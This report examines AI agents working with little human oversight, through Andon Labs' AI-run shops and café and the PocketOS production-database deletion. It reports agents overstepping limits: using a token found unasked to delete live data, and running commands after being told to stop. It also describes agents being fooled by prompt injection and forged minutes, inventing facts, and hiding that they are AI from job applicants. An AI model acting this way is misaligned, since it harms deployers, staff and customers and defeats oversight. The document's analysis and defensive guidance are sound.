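# AI models doing economic work with little human oversight: control, security and accountability

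## What changes when nobody checks each step

An AI agent is an AI model that can use tools, such as an email account, a bank card or a server, to take actions as well as write text. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and order goods, and individuals use them to shop and manage email. A person using an ordinary chatbot reads what it wrote before deciding what to do, and so can catch a mistake while it is still a draft. An agent acts, reads the result and acts again, perhaps hundreds of times before anyone looks. By then it may have made a wrong payment, sent a message containing an error or deleted a file by mistake.

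Responsibility for that mistake may fall on several people or companies. The developer is the company that trains the model. The deployer is the person or firm that puts an agent to work and gives it access to systems or money. The counterparty is anyone who deals with the agent from outside, such as a customer, seller or supplier. Counterparties matter here because they can lose money through an agent they did not choose and cannot inspect.

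### How an agent acts

The owner of a hypothetical hardware shop gives an agent a standing task to watch the stock, reorder whatever runs low, and spend no more than $200 on any one order. The agent can look up stock counts, exchange email with suppliers and pay with the shop's card.

An AI model only produces text, and an ordinary program does everything else. The program sends the model the owner's task, a description of the tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model returns a request in a fixed format, such as a request for the number of 6 mm bolts on the shelf. The program runs the lookup, adds the answer (12 left) to the record and sends the whole record to the model again. The model's next output is a request for the supplier's price list, and the one after that is a request to order 40 bolts. The program places the order, charges the card and adds the receipt to the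 record. This loop continues until the model outputs a message that the job is finished, or until the program reaches a limit that somebody set on steps, time or money.

Now suppose that the supplier sells these bolts in boxes of 100, at $4.50 a box. The agent's order for 40 has bought 4,000 bolts for $180. Nothing in the record looks wrong. The receipt confirms an order for 40, the price is under the owner's limit, and in every later round the agent assumes the bolts are taken care of. Anyone who had worked in the shop for a week would have caught the error on the price list, but nobody checked the order, so the owner finds out only when the bolts are delivered.

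### Instructions and permissions

The owner's $200 rule could be an instruction to the agent or a limit on its permissions. An instruction is what the deployer tells the agent to do or not to do. If she typed the rule into the task, the model reads it along with everything else and will probably follow it, but no part of the program enforces it. A permission is what the agent's access technically allows it to do, regardless of its instructions. If she asked her bank to decline any charge above $200, the limit holds even when the model misreads a price or loses track of the rule in a long record.

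The same goes for an approval step, a point at which an action waits until a human allows it. The instruction "Ask me before you buy anything" becomes an approval step only once the program holds each payment until the owner presses a button.

Permissions can't make fine distinctions, though. A card limit that allows a sensible order also allows 4,000 unwanted bolts at the same price, and a limit on each order doesn't cap the total across ten orders. A single login also tends to grant several kinds of access. The email login that lets an agent write to suppliers may also let it delete the inbox, or reset the passwords of other services that send their reset links there. So most deployers rely on instructions for the finer distinctions and use permissions to prevent the worst cases. Problems arise when a deployer believes that permissions block an action, but she has only instructed the agent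 not to take it.

Prompt injection is text that an outsider plants for an agent to read and obey as if it came from the deployer. It works because the model receives the owner's task, the supplier's emails and the web page with the price list as text in the same record. To steal from the shop, an attacker could send an email stating that the supplier has changed banks and that all customers must settle their balance at a new account number before ordering. Human clerks fall for this trick too, but an attacker can hide text meant for an agent where people won't see it, such as in white letters on a white page. A single planted paragraph can also reach every agent that visits the page. Developers train their models to ignore such text and deployers add filters, but some of it still gets through. How much an attacker gains then depends mostly on the agent's permissions. An agent that holds private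 files, an email account and a payment card is a much more attractive target than one that can only read stock counts.

### Control, security and accountability

These examples raise three separate problems. Control concerns whether people can stop an agent, correct it or undo what it did. Security concerns whether outsiders can misuse it. Accountability concerns who must explain what happened, and who must pay.

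A deployer can solve one of these problems and still have the other two. The bolt order involved no attacker, so better security would not have prevented it. An owner who can switch her agent off at any moment has some control, but the supplier still expects to be paid $180. A court can make somebody pay for a deleted customer database, but that does not restore the records. The problems do overlap, though. An owner who cannot reconstruct what her agent did will struggle both to correct it and to explain it to an angry supplier.

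The supplier's claim for the price of the bolts is a matter of contract. Harm that no contract covers falls under the general rules of liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, and three of those rules come up again and again in arguments about AI:

- Under negligence, people must pay for harm that they caused by failing to take reasonable care.
- Under strict liability, they must pay for harm they caused even if they took every care.
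- An employer must pay for wrongs that staff commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing careless.

Liability law fits agents awkwardly. An agent is legally software, so nobody can sue it and it owns nothing to pay with. It does an employee's work but is not an employee, so the rule that makes employers liable for their staff would have to be read broadly to cover it. That leaves a claimant looking for a careless human. The deployer may answer that nobody could have foreseen this particular mistake, and the developer may answer that it had never heard of the shop. When a person approved each order, the claimant could at least ask whether that person had read it carefully. Without that person, negligence is harder to argue, because it depends on whether a careful owner would have let the orders go out unread, and there is not yet much settled custom to judge that by.

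### Why the checking thins out

If the owner's agent makes 300 tool calls a day and she needs a minute to understand each one, reading them all would take her five hours. Paying someone $20 an hour to do it would cost her $100 a day to supervise an agent she took on to save work. The agent may also finish its 300 calls before lunch, so the reader would fall behind. With ten branches and ten agents, the reading would take fifty hours a day.

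Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) summarizes research on more than 700 software firms, where coding agents increased the amount of code that developers produced but not the amount of software that the firms shipped. According to *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, a French account of such research, review times rose by 49%, and the wait for human reviewers canceled out all the time saved in writing the first draft. These firms kept checking and lost the speed they had hoped to gain. The figures do not show that any of them responded by checking less, but a firm might have reason to, especially if a competitor already does.

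A deployer that stops checking each step usually still reviews the finished work, a sample of it, or only actions above a certain price. Google, for example, checks code at the end. The company said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous fall, and EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that engineers approve this code. An engineer who approves a finished change sees what the agent proposes to add, but she may see little of what it read, tried and discarded along the way, and nothing of any action it took outside the code.

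### How much agents do already

The problem now also arises in private homes, where people use OpenAI's consumer agents, called Dots. On December 2, 2026, the company opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month; they had previously come with a $100 plan. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) describes Dots that browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) explains that each Dot has its own cloud computer and keeps working after the user has closed the chat. In the United States, a Dot can also check out at an online store, but the user still approves every purchase. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (2026), a Dot finds a $300 price cut on a television its user bought a few weeks earlier, looks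 up the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

In these examples, the user approves the step that puts their money or name at stake, and the AI monitors and reads without approval up to that point. That seems reasonable. The arrangement also makes the subscriber a deployer, who decides which inbox and which card to connect, usually without an IT department to ask.

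How long a task an agent can complete on its own is more contested. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, rates a task's difficulty by the time a human expert would need for it. Cotra (2026) explained the measure in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. At that time, the new leading model succeeded about half the time on software tasks of roughly 12 hours, with a wide uncertainty range of about 5 to 66 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's results with longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the best models now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. The week is a rough figure because most of the human times in the new set are estimates. Where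 a score is based on success about half the time, someone still has to check whether the agent completed a given task correctly.

Inside the companies that build them, AI models appear to manage much shorter tasks than benchmark projections suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI to estimate how long a real task could be for a model to succeed 80% of the time. Faisal reports the results as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine hours and six. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation, since Naam compared the company data with projected values rather than direct measurements of the same work. But a gap is also to be expected because much office work lacks the clear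 descriptions and automatic tests of success that benchmark tasks have.

METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its own researchers, and the staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met its standard for employees. Agents are strongest, then, where a program can easily check the result. They are weaker where a person has to judge it, which is the kind of checking a busy deployer most wants to give up.

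Even the companies that build AI models still keep people in the work. Google's October safety report on one of its models, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds that AI is automating some parts of AI research and development, but that humans remain involved and the end-to-end work has not sped up significantly. Those humans know the models about as well as anyone does. A hardware shop whose AI agent pays suppliers directly has no such staff.

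Anyone who hands work to an agent without checking each step faces three questions. How should they plan for the agent's failure, so that someone can stop it, undo the damage or carry on without it? Who is accountable to the counterparty when no human approved the step that caused the harm? And what can limit the harm itself, since the plan may fail and a lawsuit comes only afterward?

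## Shops and a café managed by AI

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, has run the most extensive public tests of an AI agent as a manager. Since 2025 it has put agents in charge of vending machines, a gift shop and a café, with real money and customers, and has published accounts of what went wrong. At the gift shop and the café, the agent also manages human staff.

### Project Vend

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic worked with Andon Labs to let one of its Claude models run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent, which staff called Claudius, could search the web, email suppliers, keep notes, change prices and message customers on Slack. Its instructions were to make a profit and keep its balance above zero. Andon Labs restocked the fridge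 by hand and also acted as the wholesaler, without telling Claudius.

Claudius lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. After one employee ordered a tungsten cube as a joke, the cubes became popular, and Claudius sold them for less than it had paid. It also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it offered them again within days. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

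On March 31, Claudius described a conversation with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, where no such person worked. When a real employee objected, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed its contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees told it that a language model can't do that, it tried to send a series of emails to Anthropic's security team. It returned to normal after writing a note about an imaginary meeting at which security had explained its behavior as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic never worked out what had triggered the episode, but warned that agents built on similar models may go wrong for similar reasons, in which case one fault could appear in many businesses at once.

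Anthropic published a second post titled *Project Vend* in December 2025. It had moved Claudius to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and changed the software around it. Claudius could now see what each item had cost and collect payment before placing an order. New prompts made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic ranked these required procedures among its most effective changes. Anthropic still did not let Claudius pay for anything directly, so a human had to make each purchase.

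Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, a second agent called Seymour Cash, but this worked less well. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. The two agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. On some nights they messaged each other until morning about "eternal transcendence."

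Claudius remained easy to fool and knew little about the law. It and Seymour were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius offered that person a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. During a vote on the CEO agent's name, it accepted one employee's claim about how a whole department had voted and announced that a staff member named Mihir was now the chief executive.

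The Wall Street Journal got its own vending machine in mid-November 2025, and nearly 70 journalists tried to persuade Claudius, the agent running it, to give away its stock. One spent more than 140 messages convincing Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it then announced a day of free goods. Another cited an invented company rule, and Claudius cut all prices to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, and was soon more than $1,000 in the red. Anthropic then installed the newer version, with Seymour in charge, and for a while the two agents refused every special request. A reporter then showed them a forged company charter and forged minutes saying that the board had suspended Seymour's powers of approval. After some discussion, the agents accepted the minutes and made everything free again.

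Seymour's sign-off worked as an approval step only as long as two models kept following their instructions. A human approver might also have believed the minutes, but could have asked someone in person whether the board existed.

### Andon Market

For its next test, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card, internet access and the goal of making a profit. The shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026 and sells books, candles, prints and games. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. It watches the shop through security cameras and deals with people by email and phone.

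Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone. It offered some of them work after a single call of five to fifteen minutes, and it sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. Luna said that mentioning this in the advertisement "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants." That is probably true, but the fact that it could affect their decision is a good reason to tell them. The day after the shop opened, Luna lost the staff rota and had to email every employee to ask if someone could come in. It also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on sale.

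In August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed a worker, the first time to its knowledge that an AI boss had fired a human. TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarized an article in The Decoder, gives the most detail. Before the worker started, Luna had written an employee handbook that called for a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days and allowed dismissal for further lateness. The worker was late to 17 of 23 shifts and once, when working alone, opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna formally recorded six of the late arrivals and said nothing about the other eleven. The worker had also bought snacks on the company card and left the shop floor without permission.

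Luna took no further action until people at Andon Labs stepped in. They told it to conduct "a deep memory search" for its own rules and then, as quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), to "think about if this [employee] is really the right fit." Luna found the handbook and proposed a warning. It did not go through the whole history until a member of Andon's staff replied that the worker had already had written warnings. It then recommended dismissal, with a final warning and a two-week improvement plan as the alternative. People at the lab reviewed and accepted the advice. Pirate Wires (2026) reports that one of them also had to break the news, because Luna thought the worker should hear it in a conversation.

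Humans noticed the problem, supplied a missing fact and carried out the decision. They may also have influenced it, since a manager can guess what the owner has in mind when the owner says it's time to consider whether someone is the right fit.

Andon Labs then replayed the case three times on each of seven models. Four recommended dismissal every time. The more capable models did so more consistently, except OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, which never recommended it. In a later test, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model known for flattering its users, chose dismissal in 20% of runs. Three runs per model is a small sample. If the replays included the same heavy hint, they also measured how models respond to it, and they can't show whether any model would have raised the lateness unprompted.

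The search for a replacement got less attention but may be more revealing. One applicant's file raised several concerns, including a long list of short jobs. In all 21 replays the models recommended hiring this person, and they read the short jobs as broad experience. When Andon Labs reminded them of what the dismissed worker had done, the models asked for references first in 18 of the 21 replays. Luna could not reach any of the referees, but it still gave the applicant a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring them. The models did the same in 17 of 21 replays. The applicant was rejected only because Andon Labs required at least one referee to answer.

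### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026, managed by an AI agent called Mona that runs on Google's Gemini. Baristas make the coffee and receive Mona's instructions over Slack. Mona arranged the electricity and internet, got a permit for outdoor seating, advertised for staff and opened accounts with bakeries. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona ordered too much bread on some days and ordered it too late on others, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins.

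Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon's own account of Mona ordering 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas eventually displayed the strangest purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame."

By May the café had taken in $5,700, and less than $5,000 remained of its budget of about $21,000, the Associated Press (2026) reported. Much of the roughly $16,000 spent went on one-time setup costs, according to Daily Sabah, so the needless supplies that Landymore blamed, such as gloves and napkins, can't account for all of it. The later results are harder to attribute to setup costs. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, found in November that the café makes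 fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days the fees for running the model, which depend on how much text it reads and writes, equal or exceed the café's revenue.

### Why the agents made these mistakes

An agent's model works only from the record that the program sends it, and that record must fit in the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. After a few weeks of emails, orders and messages, a shop's record no longer fits, so the program has to drop or shorten the older parts. The agent can save notes in files, but a note reaches the model only if something prompts it to look the note up. Luna's handbook, for example, was still in storage the whole time. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs attributed Mona's orders to the limited context window. Once an earlier purchase has dropped out of the window, nothing in it shows the model that the café already owns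 a cupboard full of gloves.

A model also produces output only when the program calls it, usually because a message has arrived or a timer has gone off. Seventeen late arrivals reach it as separate, minor events, each perhaps with an apology. The pattern appears only if somebody counts them, and Luna received no prompt to do so. A human manager would notice it without a reminder by the third time in a month that she had to open the shop herself.

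Another reason for the gullibility is that developers train these models to be helpful. Anthropic suspects that this training led Claudius to make business decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice." Claudius also had few ways to check what people told it, and it had no record that contradicted a reporter's claim about a board vote.

Ordinary software could prevent some of these failures. A time clock that counts late arrivals and shows the model the policy after the third would have revealed Luna's problem within weeks. The successful changes in Project Vend were of this kind, such as showing the purchase price beside each item. It is harder to write software that detects forged minutes or accounts for the need for a stove to cook eggs.

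### Publicity and older models

Andon Labs has good reasons to want attention. According to *Andon Labs*, a listing by its investor Y Combinator, the startup calls safety from human oversight "a mirage" and is building autonomous organizations of its own. The first firing by an AI makes a better headline than a lab reminding its software of a rule, and the shorter account also spreads more widely. The OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an AI-written entry in a public incident database, states that the AI fired the worker and that the shop suffered heavy losses.

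But most of the embarrassing details, including the reminder, come from Andon Labs itself, and outsiders who dealt with the agents describe similar failures. An employee at Andon Market told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had, under "a damn near non-entity," and that he worried that Luna was not making money. A larger weakness of these tests is that nobody gave a human manager the same shop, budget and lease for comparison, and new shops and cafés often lose money. The published accounts also do not count the orders and emails that went well. They are good evidence of the kinds of mistakes agents make, but not of how often they make them.

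The complaint about old models is fair for the first Claudius, whose model is now far behind the best. The model used at the Wall Street Journal also had fewer safeguards than the ones Anthropic sells. But Luna is much more recent, and it still lost track of its own handbook. Its model is Claude Opus 4.8 according to the Star and Sonnet 4.6 according to The Next Web, both from 2026. In the hiring replays, all seven models made the same lenient choice.

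The replays suggest that models become more willing to dismiss people as they improve. Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson, quoted in The Star, warned that developers are increasingly training models "to be more ruthless and follow goals." Harsher AI managers would shift the harm from owners, who lose money when a manager is too lenient, to staff.

### Who was protected

Andon Labs, not Luna, is the legal employer of the staff at Andon Market. It guarantees their pay and gives them the full protection of labor law. When it opened the shop, the company wrote, "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone," and then added "For now," Fortune (2026) reports. According to Moneywise, Andon Labs personnel approve significant purchases and step in when a decision looks illegal or unethical. They had reason to step in when Luna approved a seven-day working week, for which California law can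 require extra pay that Andon Labs would have owed.

Andon Labs would bear the financial loss if Luna's shop failed, because it put up the $100,000 and owes the rent for three years. *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post in Luna's name, is therefore wrong in financial terms to argue that Luna "owns the outcomes" and that the failure would be Luna's. Some proposals would give agents a legal identity and assets of their own, but Luna has neither. InternetUA's *Закупив помідори і яйця. Як ШІ керує шведською кав'ярнею* (2026) reports that an academic at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology asked who would be to blame if a customer of the café got food poisoning. At a business like Andon Market, where a solvent company backs the agent, a claimant at least knows whom to approach first.

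These protections depend on Andon Labs being an unusual employer. Its business is studying agents, it has two workplaces to watch, and journalists follow what it does. A chain that put agents in charge of 200 shops to save on managers' salaries would have little reason to pay people to reread each personnel file. Petersson also complains, in Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, that Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave doesn't cover AIs as employers.

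People who were not employees had less protection. Some job applicants did not know that their interviewer was software. In June, John Torous and Jill Noorily, who work in a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division, tried to buy two mugs at Andon Market, where customers order by picking up a telephone and talking to Luna. Luna was offline, and the employee in the shop was not authorized to take cash, a card or an online payment. Torous and Noorily exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks, receiving failed payment links and contradictory instructions, and the mugs arrived broken.

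## The PocketOS database deletion and how to plan for recovery

Andon Labs set up its shops to see what would go wrong, but PocketOS was using a coding agent for routine programming when the agent deleted the company's live database on Friday, April 24, 2026. PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Saturday morning, those firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars.

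PocketOS's founder, Crane, described the deletion on X that Saturday in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Abdelwahab replied the following Tuesday for Railway, the company that hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Each had a company to defend, but they agree on most of the facts.

### Nine seconds

PocketOS ran one copy of its software for customers, called production, and another for testing changes, called staging. Railway keeps a database on a volume, which works like a rented disk drive. The agent was part of Cursor, a code editor, and ran on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model.

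The agent was working in staging when it hit a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. To do this it needed a token, a string of characters that works as a password for software, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway accepted it for any command. The agent then sent one request to Railway's API, which programs use to give Railway commands. The API required no confirmation, and the volume turned out to hold the production database. Crane said the deletion took nine seconds.

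The agent had two written rules that should have prevented the deletion. It was never to guess, and it was never to run destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git is a program that tracks changes to code, so the second rule did not strictly cover a request to a hosting company, though any engineer would have understood that the same caution applied. Both rules were only instructions and did not limit the agent's access, which came from a token that permitted far more than its owner knew.

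When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. This "confession" made headlines, but it is weak evidence of what went wrong. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and from the conversation so far. An angry owner's request for an explanation is very likely to prompt an apology.

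### The missing backups

Railway's ordinary backups are snapshots tied to the volume, so deleting the volume deletes them too. The newest other copy PocketOS could find was three months old. Restoring it let the rental firms log in again, but all bookings and new accounts since late January were missing. Crane spent Saturday helping the firms reconstruct their bookings from Stripe payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Stripe was still billing some newer customers whose PocketOS accounts no longer existed.

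When Crane published his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Some later reports give 30 hours as the length of the outage, but full recovery, which Crane announced on Sunday, took longer. Crane told ABC News that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, got the data restored within 30 minutes of finding out (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full."

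The data came from a second set of copies, which Railway keeps at another site in case of hardware failure or natural disaster. Abdelwahab explains that the agent's request had also deleted the entries for the backups, so they looked unavailable on the customer's screen.

The technical work therefore took half an hour, and nearly all the rest of the two days was spent reaching someone who could order it. It is unclear why that took so long. Crane had tagged Cooper on X within ten minutes. In his post, Crane quotes a reply from Cooper but later complains that Cooper has not responded publicly.

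### Whose design was at fault

Crane blames Cursor for advertising guardrails that failed, but he criticizes Railway more harshly. Railway let a single request destroy a production volume, kept the backups in the same place as the data, and issued tokens that allowed any action. The day before the deletion, it had also promoted a service for connecting AI agents to customers' accounts. Crane says this service has the same weaknesses.

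Abdelwahab answers that the API carried out an authenticated request, as it would for any customer's script. Railway already offered narrower tokens, limited to one workspace, project or environment, but the one used here covered the whole account. He concedes that Railway's setup process made the broadest token the easiest to create. He also says the new service uses short-lived tokens for projects that the user selects, which would make it safer than Crane suggests.

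Both have a point about the token. Crane needed one that could only manage domains. The narrower tokens that Abdelwahab lists for a customer's own scripts are restricted in where they work, but apparently not in what they can do there. Web domains usually belong to the live site, so a token limited to production could have managed PocketOS's domains and still deleted its production database.

The same API request had already destroyed another Railway customer's data. On April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, asked for help on Railway's forum after deleting the wrong one of two volumes. An employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, while customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. The post mentions no AI agent, which weakens the contrast between agents and humans who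 hesitate before a bad command in Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), a notice of the changes that followed the PocketOS case.

The employee's answer is also hard to reconcile with PocketOS's recovery. If Railway kept copies at another site, it might have offered one to this customer too. Perhaps there was no usable copy, or the employee did not know to look. But Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views by the end of the month, and a customer with an ordinary support request can't count on that much attention.

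PocketOS made mistakes of its own. Railway's documentation had warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Railway had also been asked, on an earlier question-and-answer page titled *Volume Backups*, how backups help after a volume is deleted, and its reply began "It doesn't." PocketOS had left a powerful token where the agent could read it, and it had no recent copy of its own stored elsewhere. The design fault was mostly Railway's, as the company effectively admitted by changing the API within a week. But PocketOS was responsible for keeping an independent copy, regardless of whom the rental firms might be able to sue.

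### Similar losses, and how often they happen

In 2025, before the PocketOS deletion, the investor Jason Lemkin said that an agent from the coding company Replit had deleted a live database during an experiment. eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* reports that Replit's chief executive called the deletion "unacceptable" and later said the data had been restored.

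Newer models have made similar mistakes. In July 2026, a developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to the database of a personal website. According to SecurityLab, a Russian news site that summarized the developer's Reddit post, the agent ran a tool that needs a scratch database, but gave the tool the live database's address instead. The tool empties its scratch database before it starts, so it reset all 22 tables. Much of the content was restored from backups and other sources, but the developer still had to rebuild parts of the site.

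In September, another developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. In November, a law professor lost an entire syllabus and a year of lecture notes after asking Claude to renumber some pages, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

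A Swedish case from October shows why a simple count of these stories would be unreliable. Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, reported that unnamed sources had told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent deleted a finished season of the reality show *The Challenge*. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a technical breakdown. After investigating, it blamed "the human factor," according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, covered the denial five days after the original story. Whoever deleted the files, a backup had also failed. Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*, reports that the season needs a complete re-edit and will not air until 2027.

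AI incident databases repeat errors and omissions from press coverage. The AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) reproduces an article that gives the wrong date and predates the recovery. The AI-written summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* also leaves out the recovery, and the entry lists real estate among the industries affected.

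Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. Cyera sells security software, so it has a reason to look hard for such cases. Like Andon Labs' accounts, its count leaves out the work that went well, so it doesn't show how often agents cause damage. The same 188 cases would be alarming among ten thousand agents but negligible among a hundred million. It would also help to know how often people delete the wrong thing, as the Railway customer did on April 13.

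### Recovery point and recovery time

Engineers describe a recovery with two numbers. The recovery point is how much recent data a company loses, measured as the time between its last usable copy and the failure. The recovery time is how long the service takes to return after the failure. A company that copies its books at midnight and loses them at noon has a recovery point of 12 hours, no matter how quickly it reopens.

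The numbers for PocketOS depend on which copy the company could use. The table uses 3 p.m. on Friday as the time of the deletion. That hour is an assumption, because Crane says only that it happened in the afternoon.

| Copy used | Recovery point | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month-old backup (what happened first) | About three months | At most about 30 hours |
| Railway's copy at another site (what happened next) | Little or nothing | About two days |
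| Deleted volume, held for 48 hours | Nothing | 30 minutes (10 to notice, as Crane did; 20 to restore, invented) |
| Own nightly copy, made at 3 a.m. (invented) | 12 hours | 2 hours (invented) |

PocketOS first restored an old copy of its data fairly quickly, but with a huge gap. A slower second recovery left almost no gap. The company presumably also had to merge the two copies, because its customers had spent the weekend adding bookings to the old one.

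Delayed deletion would have worked better than both, but only if somebody noticed in time. If a database is deleted at 3 p.m. on Friday, the 48 hours end at 3 p.m. on Sunday. A car rental firm will notice a missing database on a Saturday. An accounting firm that closes for the weekend might return on Monday to find its data permanently deleted, unless someone had seen the email with a restoration link that Railway sends after a deletion.

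### A recovery plan

The easiest precaution is to keep powerful tokens away from the agent. A deployer can run it on a machine that holds no other passwords and give it a read-only database login. SecurityLab recommends that as the default, along with a separate test database and human confirmation before any command that deletes data or changes the database's structure. Keeping tokens away from the agent also means checking every file it can open for them, because an agent trying to get around a problem may search files unrelated to its task.

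Delayed deletion is the next safeguard, for mistakes that permissions don't prevent. Since the PocketOS case, Railway has kept volumes deleted through its API for 48 hours, as it already did for those deleted on its website, and it now delays deleting their backups too. But this only helps when a volume has been deleted. In May, muckenhammer-create (2026) asked for help in *Production Data Loss* after replacing a volume, and learned that the 48 hours don't apply to a volume that a customer has wiped. In another forum thread, *Volume data loss*, the tables were empty but the volume was intact, so there was no deletion to undo, and the customer had never set up backups.

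An agent could easily empty a table that way. The owner can undo the mistake with point-in-time recovery, which logs every change so that the database can be restored to the minute before it happened. Railway lists the feature among its updates for May 15. According to Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, customers can go back about four weeks, but not to before the day they turned the feature on.

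With staged changes, the agent prepares changes that take effect only when somebody applies them. Railway's website works this way and shows the user a list of the proposed changes. This is an approval step as long as the agent has no permission to apply the changes itself. Larger companies can also stage a change by trying it on a few machines before the rest, and they have more need to do so now that AI is finding security flaws faster. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reported in November that IT teams were rushing to fix such flaws and that some of the fixes had caused outages.

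At least one backup should be somewhere the agent's tokens can't reach. Railway tells customers that only copies they export themselves will survive the deletion of a volume, which suggests they shouldn't count on being rescued as PocketOS was. Its instructions are to store these copies in the same project or, alternatively, with an outside provider. The outside provider is safer, because an account-wide token could presumably delete the project and the copies in it together. At Railway's price of 1.5 cents per gigabyte per month, a firm with a hypothetical 20-gigabyte database could keep 30 uncompressed daily copies for about $9 a month.

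A stop procedure can limit what an agent does after a mistake, though it would not have saved PocketOS's database, since nobody can react within nine seconds. Abdelwahab observes that agents tend to keep going after a mistake and sometimes make things worse while trying to repair it. Telling the agent to stop may not be enough. Crane cites a Cursor user who typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" in December 2025; the agent acknowledged the message, then ran more commands. The procedure should therefore start by shutting down the program that runs the agent's tools and canceling the agent's tokens. Someone on every shift needs to know how to do both, and whom to call at the hosting company. Staff should save the agent's record before anyone restarts the agent, or they may never find out what it did.

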